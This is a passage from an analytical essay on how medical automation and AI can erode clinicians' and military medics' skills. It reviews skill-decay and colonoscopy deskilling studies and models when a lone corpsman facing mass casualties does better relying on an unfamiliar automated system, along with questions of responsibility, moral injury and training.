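2. Instructors drop manual fluid control from the course, because graduates will seldom need it, and use the hours for something else.
3. Planners notice that one medic with controllers can look after as many patients as two could without them, and cut posts.
4. Supply officers stop buying the manual equipment, which few people can now use.
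5. When the controllers need replacing, nobody seriously considers going back, because the people, the training and the equipment have all gone.

Each of these decisions looks sensible at the time. The controller outperforms the medics by more each year, even if it never improves, because the medics are getting worse. This widening gap makes the next cut easier to defend.

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, describes this process as starting when technology takes over a task and the human skill then atrophies. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers treat over-reliance on AI as a cause of deskilling and others as a result. It would be both in a loop like this one, where relying on AI weakens people's skills and weaker skills make them rely on it more.

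Natali and colleagues also cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who warns that the loss of know-how becomes irreversible after a certain point. His warning seems too strong for basic medical skills, which people can relearn quickly, but it could be true of an organisation that has no instructors left.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which people lose an ability they once had, from "upskilling inhibition", in which they never get the chance to develop it. Deskilling happens to an experienced doctor who stops reading heart traces by eye, and upskilling inhibition happens to a trainee who has only ever seen the computer's reading. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about computer-read heart traces, one participant described worries about juniors "born into that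 system".

*Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons* (Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at a Massachusetts sports stadium in which 465 members of the public tried to put a tourniquet on a simulated casualty. Of those without training, 16% did it correctly, compared with 88% of those who had just taken a one-hour course. Everyone eventually took the course, and when the researchers retested 303 people three to nine months later, 54.5% succeeded. That was well below the 88% seen right after training, but still more than three times the rate among people who had never learned.

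The untrained participants succeeded 20% of the time with flashcards and 23% with recorded instructions, neither significantly better than with no help. More than half of those given these prompts did not use them as intended. An army that stopped teaching tourniquet use because a device could explain it would take a considerable risk, although a modern assistant that can see the wound and answer questions might do better than a recording.

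Novices can also fail to learn while appearing to work normally. *Brainrot (2026)* summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, especially if they used the assistant passively.

### How fast skills fade

A simple model of skill decay is

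S(t) = S₀ × exp(−kt).

S₀ is the level of skill just after training, t is the time since then, and k is the rate of decay. Refresher training raises the skill again and resets t to zero.

For *Primary mass casualty incident triage* (2018), Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues taught a triage method to ambulance staff and disaster volunteers in Bavaria in a four-hour course, then had them sort dummies that carried cards describing their condition. Professional paramedics put 84% of the dummies in the right category at first and 71% about 15 months later. After a 45-minute refresher lecture, they got 88% right.

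k is the natural logarithm of 84/71 (0.168) divided by 15.2 months, or 0.011 per month, so a paramedic loses about 1.1% of the remaining skill each month. The table uses this rate to estimate how many of 40 casualties a paramedic would sort correctly if every refresher brought the score back to 88%.

| Time since the course | No refreshers | Just before the yearly refresher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 34 of 40 (84%) | – |
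| 12 months | 29 of 40 (74%) | 29 of 40 (74%) |
| 24 months | 26 of 40 (64%) | 31 of 40 (77%) |
| 36 months | 23 of 40 (56%) | 31 of 40 (77%) |

Under the model, a paramedic who starts at 88% can also go ln(88/80)/k, or between eight and nine months, before needing another refresher to stay above 80%.

The estimate of k is rough. Dittmar and colleagues recruited participants separately for each session, so the scores do not come from exactly the same people. The paramedics also had the written method in front of them throughout, which probably slowed the decline. The decline looks much worse when measured by the share of paramedics who would have passed the triage exam, which fell from 89% to 33%.

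Other groups forget much faster. Ghazanfar, Fares and colleagues tested 456 military personnel in the United Arab Emirates, most of them soldiers with no medical background (*Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses*, 2022). Their average score on written triage scenarios was 96.8 just after the course, 87.4 after 30 days and 76.1 after 60. That makes k about 0.12 per month, 11 times the paramedics' rate. Each test used new questions, so part of the fall could be due to harder ones.

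If the soldiers kept forgetting at this rate, they would score about 22 after a year, which is worse than picking one of four triage categories at random. So the model cannot be right over long periods. Skills often level off instead. In the stadium trial, people tested nine months after the course did no worse than those tested after three. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of medical students who retained 90% of their resuscitation training after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42.

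A better formula therefore has a floor, F, below which the skill does not fall:

S(t) = F + (S₀ − F) × exp(−kt).

For tourniquets, F might be around 55%. For someone who never learned, the level stays near 16%.

Not all studies find a clear decline. In *Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention*, firefighters given one hour of triage training still had the skill six months later when tested on paper. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a review that pooled 18 studies of children, found declines that were not statistically significant. By contrast, de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues (2014), in *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills*, found that only 2% of medical students passed both their first-aid and life-support tests a year after the course. After two years, 5% passed. Forgetting can't explain that increase, but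 perhaps some students had practised in the meantime, or the weaker ones had skipped the test.

How well people retain emergency skills seems to depend heavily on what they do at work between courses. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* reports that scores changed significantly over time among nurses on general wards but not among those in critical care. The study can't show how individual nurses changed, but critical-care nurses resuscitate patients more often, so the difference is probably due to practice on the job. Automating a routine task would also remove the practice people get from doing it.

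Maintaining emergency skills through formal training takes more effort than most organisations make. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills (2019)* reports a randomised trial in which 167 participants practised resuscitation at different intervals for a year. By the end, 58% of those who practised monthly could perform it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year.

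### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off by examination date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

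The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors were missing them in about 60 more patients per thousand.

But the two groups of patients may have differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the centres did almost twice as many of these examinations as before.

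*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* sums up other objections. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, and those are the adenomas that matter most to patients.

Another result in the study points to a change in the patients or the working conditions. In the months after the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should not have fallen below that earlier rate. But the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the same pattern could appear if the AI did little to help.

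A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
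|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a drop that large seems unlikely in Norway. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker evidence, because some did very few examinations in the last phase and all had gained up to two years of ordinary experience. Losing the AI may have made little difference to the experienced doctors because it had not helped them.

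Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using AI. In a mass-casualty emergency, though, a temporary loss of skill could be almost as harmful as a permanent one. A medic whose device fails halfway through treating 40 Marines would, like the Polish doctors, have been using AI until recently, and would not have weeks to readjust.

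A three-year Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after they began using AI. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

There is even less research on other medical skills. In a systematic review, Natali and colleagues searched three databases and found 22 papers that dealt directly with AI and deskilling in medicine. Six were interview studies, and most of the others were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. The review identifies 17 concerns, in areas such as physical examination, diagnosis and clinical judgement. It is a good guide to what doctors and researchers fear, but interviews can't show whether anyone's skill has declined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of clinical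 reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### When the AI disappears without warning

Experiments on other tasks more closely resemble a sudden system failure. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a series of fraction problems. Some participants could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the answers in advance. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone had to solve three more alone.

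People who had earlier been given the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying from it. The AI group may therefore have been less able from the start.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which is probably the fairer estimate of the effect. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

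How people had used the AI made a larger difference. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the figures don't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score. *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)* also concludes that deskilling depends on how people use AI, not only on whether they have it. It adds that discouraging people from handing over the work may prevent losses but has not yet made them better than people who never had AI.

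These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The group without AI had practiced more, and the AI group may have lost the habit of trying. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers. A medic with a bleeding patient has a strong reason to persist, so the skipping result is probably weak evidence about medics.

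An experiment with logic puzzles suggests why organisations might not notice a decline in their staff's skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused this gap. But those who asked were faster with the AI than they were later without it, while the others got faster. A hospital that measures its staff only while the AI is running would overestimate what they can do alone.

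### What happened to pilots

This happened earlier in aviation. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover, even though the speed readings soon came back. All 228 people on board died.

Doctors on both sides of the colonoscopy debate refer to aviation. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) mention autopilots as a technology that people learned to trust while their skills shifted. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

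Airline travel became far safer as automation spread over several decades, so pilots' weaker manual skills did not cancel out its benefits. But airliners still carry two pilots who have learned to fly by hand and whose airlines test them regularly. Aviation shows what can happen when people lose practice but keep their jobs and their controls. A medic who has never learned the manual method, or whose post no longer exists, is less able to take over from a failed system than an out-of-practice pilot is.

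### When posts and equipment go

Losing a post usually does more harm than losing some skill. If two medics each take ten minutes per casualty, the last of 40 casualties waits 190 minutes for treatment. That wait rises to 228 minutes if both medics are out of practice and take 20% longer, and to 390 minutes if the army has cut one of the two posts.

Posts are also harder to restore than skills. The Bavarian paramedics recovered their triage skill in 45 minutes, but recruiting and training a new medic takes months. Manual equipment falls in between. A hand-operated blood pressure cuff is cheap and keeps for years, but an army that has thrown its cuffs away cannot get new ones to a surrounded platoon.

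The US Navy's efforts to reduce ship crews are a well-documented example of how posts disappear. *Military Personnel (2003)*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers four types of ship for which the Navy was trying to do this. The Navy's approach was to use people only where this was cost-effective. Crew cuts like these are hard to reverse, because a ship built for a small crew may not have bunks for a larger one.

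The Navy cut crews on existing ships too. According to GAO's *Military Readiness*, the crews of cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 16% between 2001 and 2009, and the Navy's estimate of how many enlisted sailors these ships needed fell by about 20%. A later GAO report, also titled *Military Readiness* (2011), found that the Navy had no firm analytical basis for some of the reductions. The Navy was also replacing instructors with computer-based courses at the time, so sailors had fewer colleagues and teachers to learn from.

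GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel, and the Navy partly restored its crews. This shows that an armed force can notice such a mistake and start to correct it. But the maintenance problems built up in peacetime, when the Navy had years to respond, whereas a shortage of medics might stay hidden until the first large battle.

The claim that armed forces will cut medics because machines can do their work is the weakest step in the loop and rests mainly on analogy. The Navy cut positions to save money, so its experience shows how positions disappear but not that automation removes them. The small AI-supported command-post staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer describe would mean real cuts, but they are still proposals. The colonoscopy studies counted adenomas and polyps and did not track jobs.

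A shortage of medics, rather than automation, could also cause the lock-in. If an army cannot fill its medical posts anyway, a controller that lets one medic do the work of two covers a vacant post instead of displacing someone. The army would still depend on the controller just as much.

### Whether the lost skills are worth keeping

Many skills are not worth keeping. Few people can do long division quickly, and nobody proposes giving up calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who uses AI to spot polyps can pay more attention to whether the camera has covered the whole bowel, which may benefit patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that people and AI together are often more capable, and that research on earlier technologies mostly contradicts the fear of deskilling.

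This argument is strong when the automated system is almost always available. Suppose a triage system is right 95% of the time, a practised medic 84% and a medic three years out of practice 56%. If the system works on 99 days out of 100, keeping the medic in practice improves average accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, or about one patient in 350, and most hospitals could find a better use for the training time.

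The calculation changes if the machine is likely to fail in an emergency. If jamming or a power cut disables it in half of all mass-casualty incidents, keeping the medic in practice adds 14 percentage points on average, or between five and six more correct decisions for every 40 casualties. Defenders of the calculator comparison need to show that the machine will be available in a mass-casualty incident, and they can't show this from its record on ordinary days. Van de Sande and colleagues partly agree. They think reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular work with the AI switched off.

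Whether a skill is worth maintaining also depends on how much training time it takes. If 45 minutes a year is enough to maintain basic triage skills, there is little reason to let them lapse, even if the machine is better. Maintaining a surgeon's skills for operations that robots normally perform would take far more time, so the case for letting those skills lapse would be stronger.

A different objection is that the human alternative never existed, so automation can't have taken it away. Hardly any medic has ever treated 40 critical casualties alone, and medics get little training for it.

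That is true of managing the whole incident. But a medic facing 40 casualties uses the same skills as a medic facing one, such as stopping bleeding, opening an airway and judging who is getting worse. The special operations medics whom Rush and colleagues surveyed could nearly always give lifesaving treatment because they had learned those skills beforehand. If machines take over such tasks in everyday care, medics will have less skill to rely on in an emergency.

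The objection does show that some systems are less worrying than others. A triage app that stays in a medic's bag until a mass-casualty emergency doesn't take away anyone's daily practice, while a controller that manages every patient's fluids might. The app could still leave a unit without a human alternative if planners relied on it when deciding how many medics to send.

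## When an unfamiliar system is still the best choice

After the drones strike, the corpsman has 40 casualties and a system that nobody in the platoon has practised with. The corpsman faces the same decision about whether to use it whether the missing medics were wounded that morning or lost their posts ten years earlier.

### Comparing the options

The choice for each casualty depends on four numbers:

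- a is the chance of survival under the automated system with a practised operator.
- d is the amount by which lack of practice lowers a.
- h(w) is the chance of survival under a medic who arrives after w minutes.
- z is the chance of survival with no care.

If a medic is coming, an unpractised operator should use the system when

a − d > h(w).

If no medic will come, the test is easier to pass:

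a − d > z.

Suppose a casualty has a 90% chance of surviving if a medic treats them at once, and that this chance falls by half a percentage point for each minute of waiting until it reaches 30%, the same as with no care. Suppose also that the automated system gives a 70% chance with a practised operator and 60% with an unpractised one. With these illustrative figures, the system is the better choice when the wait for a medic is longer than 60 minutes, or 40 minutes if the operator has practised.

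At ten minutes per Marine, the corpsman would reach the seventh after an hour. The best plan is therefore to treat six Marines by hand and leave the other 34 to the system, assuming the platoon has enough devices and enough people to attach them. About 25 of the 40 would survive under this plan. About 16 would survive if the corpsman treated everyone in turn without the devices, and 12 would survive with no care.

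The six should be the Marines whom the corpsman can help much more than the system can, and these are not always the most badly hurt. An infusion pump can't clear a blocked airway, so a choking Marine needs the corpsman first.

### Why having no alternative doesn't make reliance wrong

Losing the last medic makes the system easier to justify, because it then only has to do better than what whoever is left could do without it. Relying on it is a mistake only if using it without practice is worse than leaving it in its bag. This can happen if, for example, a rifleman spends five minutes looking for a vein, since he may let a casualty bleed who only needed a hand pressed on the wound.

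The corpsman also doesn't know what a and d are. Suppose the system is equally likely to raise the chance of survival to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average is 40%, which is still better than the 30% without it, so doubt alone is not enough reason to refuse the system.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion more formally in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when it is rational to leave a decision to an agent whose knowledge, values and available options differ from yours. Being willing to hand over every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement in values and complete trust in the agent's beliefs, but handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In the extreme case, an agent working against you is still worth using if its worst option is better than your best one.

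The corpsman can at best make the fortieth Marine wait six and a half hours, so even a system with somewhat different priorities might be better. The corpsman could let controllers run the infusions but still decide who counts as expectant. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides calculate probabilities perfectly, which no one does under fire. They also point out that as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes less useful for learning whom to trust.

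### What being unprepared costs

Even when relying on the system is right, the platoon may lose people whom a better-prepared one would have saved. Let q be the chance that the system fails and b the chance of survival under a fallback. For each casualty who depends on the system, being unprepared costs

(1 − q)d + q(b − z).

Lack of practice lowers the chance of survival by d when the system works, and lack of a fallback lowers it by b − z when the system fails. Suppose the system fails in one in four emergencies and a fallback would give a 50% chance of survival. The table shows how many of the 40 Marines would survive if they all depended on the system.

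| Preparation | System works | System fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and a fallback | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| Practice only | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| Fallback only | 24 | 20 | 23 |
| Neither | 24 | 12 | 21 |

Being unprepared leads to five more deaths on average, three from lack of practice and two from the missing fallback. But the unprepared platoon still does better with the system than without it, since only 16 would survive if the corpsman treated everyone by hand. If the system worked for an hour before failing, the loss would probably be smaller, because some patients would already be stable.

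### Where AI is more accurate than clinicians

A system may do some tasks better than a medic who is immediately available. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

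*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. The doctor or AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model had the case file and revealed a finding only when asked. If someone ordered a test that was not in the file, this model generated a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its responses found problems with only eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

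A battlefield provides much less diagnostic information than the benchmark did. An unconscious Marine can't answer questions, and a corpsman can't get a CT scan. The benchmark also scored accuracy and the cost of tests but not speed. The common criticism that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, matters less here because a lone medic has no specialists to consult.

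The bigger difference is that most wounds in Donham's story require someone to stop the bleeding more than they require a diagnosis. Suppose four of the 40 Marines have a condition that is hard to recognise. Raising diagnostic accuracy from 47% to 80% would add about one correct diagnosis among those four and would not help the other 36. The benefit would probably be larger over several days without evacuation, when infections and failing organs become harder to interpret.

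Another study used real emergency room patients. A team from Harvard and a Boston hospital compared diagnoses by o1-preview, an OpenAI model, with those of two attending physicians (Fortune, 2026). Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the AI did better overall, using only the health records available to the physicians at the time. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, current models would probably do better. But hospital staff had already examined the patients and written the records, which nobody would have done for the 40 Marines.

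Human triage is less accurate than many people assume. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, cites an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments, which found that staff had assigned the wrong urgency level in 32.2% of cases. Most of these patients got too high a level, but 3.3% of all patients, or about 176,000 people, got one that was too low. Of the patients who turned out to need lifesaving treatment, staff put only about two-thirds in the most urgent category. These were trained people in equipped hospitals, so an automated system doesn't need to be close to perfect to match a medic working under fire.

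The evidence for battlefield use is weaker. The program for allocating blood restored more simulated casualties than the Vampire guidelines when blood was short, but it was compared with a simplified version of those guidelines. Subramaniyan and colleagues left out amputations, which the real guidelines take into account, because their patient simulation could not represent them. No medic took part in the comparison. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (2025) notes that few benchmarks cover both hospital triage and triage with the sparser data available in the field.

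### What Army experts would let a machine measure

A system can't be accurate without the right measurements, and experts don't fully agree on what those are. In *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, Williams, Caldwell and colleagues surveyed 12 triage specialists for the US Army in three rounds, with a meeting after each. Agreement that an automated system should use heart rate and blood oxygen was 91%, but it was only 64% for blood pressure and for breathing rate, and less than 50% for several established scores that combine vital signs into a single number.

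The panel also wanted to keep some checks that need a person, such as shaking a casualty and shouting to see if they respond. Williams and colleagues list this as a limit on full automation. A robot could shout and watch for movement but might not be able to tell a deafened Marine from an unconscious one.

Eight of the 12 panelists had taken part in triage at a mass-casualty incident, so their views deserve some weight. But nine were physicians and only one was a medic or corpsman, so the panel did not represent most of the people who would have to use the system alone. The study also covered only what a system should measure, not whether it would sort casualties better than the panel could.

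### The necessity argument

Normally, no hospital would let an untrained person run an infusion pump for a patient in shock. The White House blueprint likewise opposed automated systems that intervene in medical care without a person considering the decision. Defenders of relying on the system anyway can appeal to necessity, the principle that breaking a rule is acceptable when following it would do more harm and there is no better option.

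Hospitals apply a similar principle through crisis standards of care, the rules they follow when they can't give everyone the usual treatment. The aim changes from doing the best for each patient to doing the most good with the available staff and supplies. *Mental health care for medical staff and affiliated healthcare workers*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the example of choosing which patients will not receive life support. Staff would have a protocol for this, but following it would go against their usual practice.

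For some surgeons, the alternative to AI is already no care at all. *Artificial intelligence for surgical care in war-torn sudan* found strong interest in AI for triage and diagnosis among surgeons there, despite poor infrastructure and little training, and describes AI as a potential lifeline. This interest shows that people facing a collapse in care may be less cautious about AI than those in well-staffed hospitals, though it doesn't show that the tools work.

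A shortage of medics justifies relying on the system only as far as the shortage requires. If a second medic arrives and can reach a Marine quickly, the comparison must include h(w) again, and the system may no longer be the best choice for that Marine. The *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, which Lee, Kenning and colleagues wrote for the British triage drone, includes the question "is the drone necessary?" It also includes a question about whether using the drone could make an enemy attack more likely, which would lower everyone's chance of survival.

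A shortage also doesn't justify every way of sorting people. Basu argues that sorting is legitimate only if it follows medical need, and worries about software that treats a patient's social identity as a sign of need. Similarly, under the ATRACT checklist, a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. By that standard, a system set to reverse triage, which makes the most badly hurt wait, would need a justification beyond the shortage itself.

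### When planners created the necessity

Critics can accept that the corpsman should use the system and still object that the planners caused the worst part of the emergency. A shipowner who provides too few lifeboats can't excuse the drownings by pointing out that the boats were full. The pandemic paper similarly accepts that the number of patients would have overwhelmed hospitals even with perfect preparation, but adds that the authorities could have done more in the time they had.

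This objection is sound, but it applies to the planners' decisions, not the corpsman's. The corpsman can only choose among the options that exist during the attack, and more Marines would die if the corpsman refused to use the system to protest poor planning. The planners had other options years earlier. In the example, they are responsible for the five deaths that practice and a fallback would have prevented, and they can't use the lack of alternatives as an excuse because providing them was their job.

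It is hard to believe that planners could not have known, when their own armed forces' exercises predict tens of thousands of casualties in eight days. They could more plausibly argue that preparation takes time and money from other things that save lives. If a platoon has a 1% chance each year of facing such an emergency, preparing 20 platoons saves an average of one life a year. Spending the same hours on tourniquet training might save more. Planners who had honestly made that comparison would have a reasonable defence, even if it turned out to be wrong.

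Accepting necessity as an excuse for everyone risks rewarding neglect, because an army that expects to be excused for having no alternative has less reason to pay for one.

### Who answers for an error

Donham asked who would be responsible if a medic deferred to an algorithm and people died. The ATRACT checklist is clear on this, at least for decision support: "Ultimate legal and ethical judgements are the responsibility of the human operator." Under the checklist, developers should let medics override the drone's advice and challenge it by repeating the triage, and should work out in advance who is responsible for errors.

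These rules are sensible for a medic with one patient and a minute to think. With 40 patients, following them would mean repeating the triage, which the corpsman could not manage in the first place. Suppose the system puts a Marine with hidden internal bleeding thirtieth on the list, and the Marine dies. An override button would not have helped, because the corpsman had no sign of the error and no time to look for one.

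People normally deserve blame for an error only if they could have known about it and done something about it. In this case, the blame is more likely to lie with people who had more time than the corpsman. A developer may have known that the system missed internal bleeding, or a commander may have issued it without training its users. If the corpsman was under orders to follow the ranking, whoever gave the order shares the responsibility. The corpsman is still responsible for obvious errors, such as walking past a Marine with a spurting artery because the phone ranked someone else higher.

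The checklist supports this division. It also requires that medics be trained in the drone's limitations and in how to evaluate its outputs. If an army skips this training but keeps the rule about operator responsibility, it is blaming medics for failing to do something it never taught them.

Sometimes nobody will be at fault for a death. A well-tested system that is right 90% of the time will still misjudge four Marines in 40. Medicine has always had deaths like this, because written triage rules also lead to mistakes. The army owes the families an investigation, which is possible only if the system keeps records. The checklist includes a way to trace which data and model produced each recommendation.

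Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* that a system's trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight as well as code. This fits the case of the lone corpsman well, since other people can do all of that work before the attack. But they wrote this position paper while the drone was still in development, and they did not test whether completing a checklist leads to fewer errors.

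### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm that can follow when someone violates their own sense of right in a high-stakes situation, or sees a person in authority violate it. Umlauf and colleagues distinguish it from exhaustion and burnout, which rest and a lighter workload can relieve. They think decision support might reduce the risk of moral injury for people who must make repeated triage decisions, partly because remote advice from experts reduces stress and uncertainty in inexperienced medics.

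This is plausible, since many people find a terrible decision easier to bear if they did not make it alone. *A Research Agenda for Humanitarian Health Ethics* suggests that aid workers make hard triage choices together to share the burden. The pandemic paper recommends that leaders remind staff that their decisions follow a protocol. A triage system could offer similar support if the corpsman knew that experienced medics had agreed on its rules.

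A corpsman can't share guilt with a phone the way they could with a colleague. One who follows a wrong ranking may feel guilty for obeying it, and one who overrides a correct ranking may feel worse, because it will be clear from the records that the system was right. A poorly prepared corpsman who discovers during an attack that commanders supplied an unfamiliar device in place of a second medic could also reasonably see that as a betrayal.

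Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger. Umlauf and colleagues call for urgent research but report no trial. A useful trial would follow medics for months after a realistic exercise, because moral injury may not be apparent right away.

The hardest decisions concern expectant casualties. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield* notes that a casualty's expectant status can change when more supplies arrive or evacuation becomes possible. A system that kept recalculating could alert the corpsman to a Marine who now had a chance, which might prevent a death and spare the corpsman years of regret. The same review found that most exercises for large-scale combat teach technical skills, not end-of-life decisions. It reports no known training programme on caring for a dying patient over hours or days, so if automation freed the corpsman to sit with a dying Marine, the corpsman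 would probably be unprepared.

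## Practising with the system before it is needed

In the example of the 40 Marines, an average of three more people die without practice. That figure assumes practice raises each casualty's chance of survival by ten percentage points when the system works. Whether real practice could do this depends on what people practise. The Patriot crews had drilled on their system but still shot down two friendly aircraft.

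### What practice has to teach

People new to a system often trust it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This requires an accurate understanding of what the system can do. For example, a corpsman who knows that an infusion controller can replace lost blood but can't stop a bleed inside the abdomen won't take a steady blood pressure as proof that the patient is safe.

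A medic who has seen the system make its typical errors in training is more likely to doubt a later reading that doesn't fit than one who has only been told that the system can fail.

Users who haven't practised with the system may not know which jobs are theirs. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a team's "shared mental model" as a common understanding of the task and each member's role. A corpsman who wrongly believes that the controller monitors the tourniquet will not go back to check it, and one who doesn't realise that it monitors blood pressure will waste time taking readings by hand.

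Even an operator who knows all this may forget to look at the screen, or freeze when it goes blank. Checking a device and taking over from it are routines that people learn by repetition, just as they learn to apply a tourniquet.

Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, thinks soldiers would learn more from working with an AI repeatedly under realistic conditions, much as they get to know a colleague, than from its explanations. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), Ryseff argues that explanations make people defer to an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. The evidence on explanations is more mixed than this, but a recent experiment supports the point about accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed AI advice changed how often people followed correct advice but did not help them tell it from incorrect advice.

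### A course in five stages

A course that covered all of this might run as follows, using simulated casualties, a triage app and infusion controllers:

1. Trainees work unaided. They sort and treat the casualties by hand, and instructors record their speed and accuracy. This gives them a method of their own and a standard for judging the machine.
2. They work with the system advising. Each trainee writes down a triage category before looking at the app's. Afterwards the instructor goes through the cases where the two differed and says which was right.
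3. They meet planted failures. The app ranks a casualty with internal bleeding thirtieth, a cuff reports a normal pressure for a patient in shock, and a controller stops without sounding its alarm. The instructor tells the trainees what they missed.
4. They supervise the system acting alone. Controllers run several infusions while the trainee treats someone else, so the trainee has to learn how often to come back and what to look at first.
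5. They lose the system in mid-exercise. With 15 of 40 casualties treated, the instructor switches everything off without warning. The trainee has to work out who has had what and carry on.

The order of the stages matters because trainees who had never worked unaided would have no method to return to in the fifth stage, and those who saw the app fail before they had seen it work might never give it a chance.

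This course combines separate parts, and nobody seems to have tested the whole of it. The closest test is the first of two Berlin experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Engineering students worked unaided, then with an automated aid that eventually gave one wrong diagnosis, and finally unaided again. But the researchers were measuring how the aid affected people, not testing a course.

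### What planted failures teach

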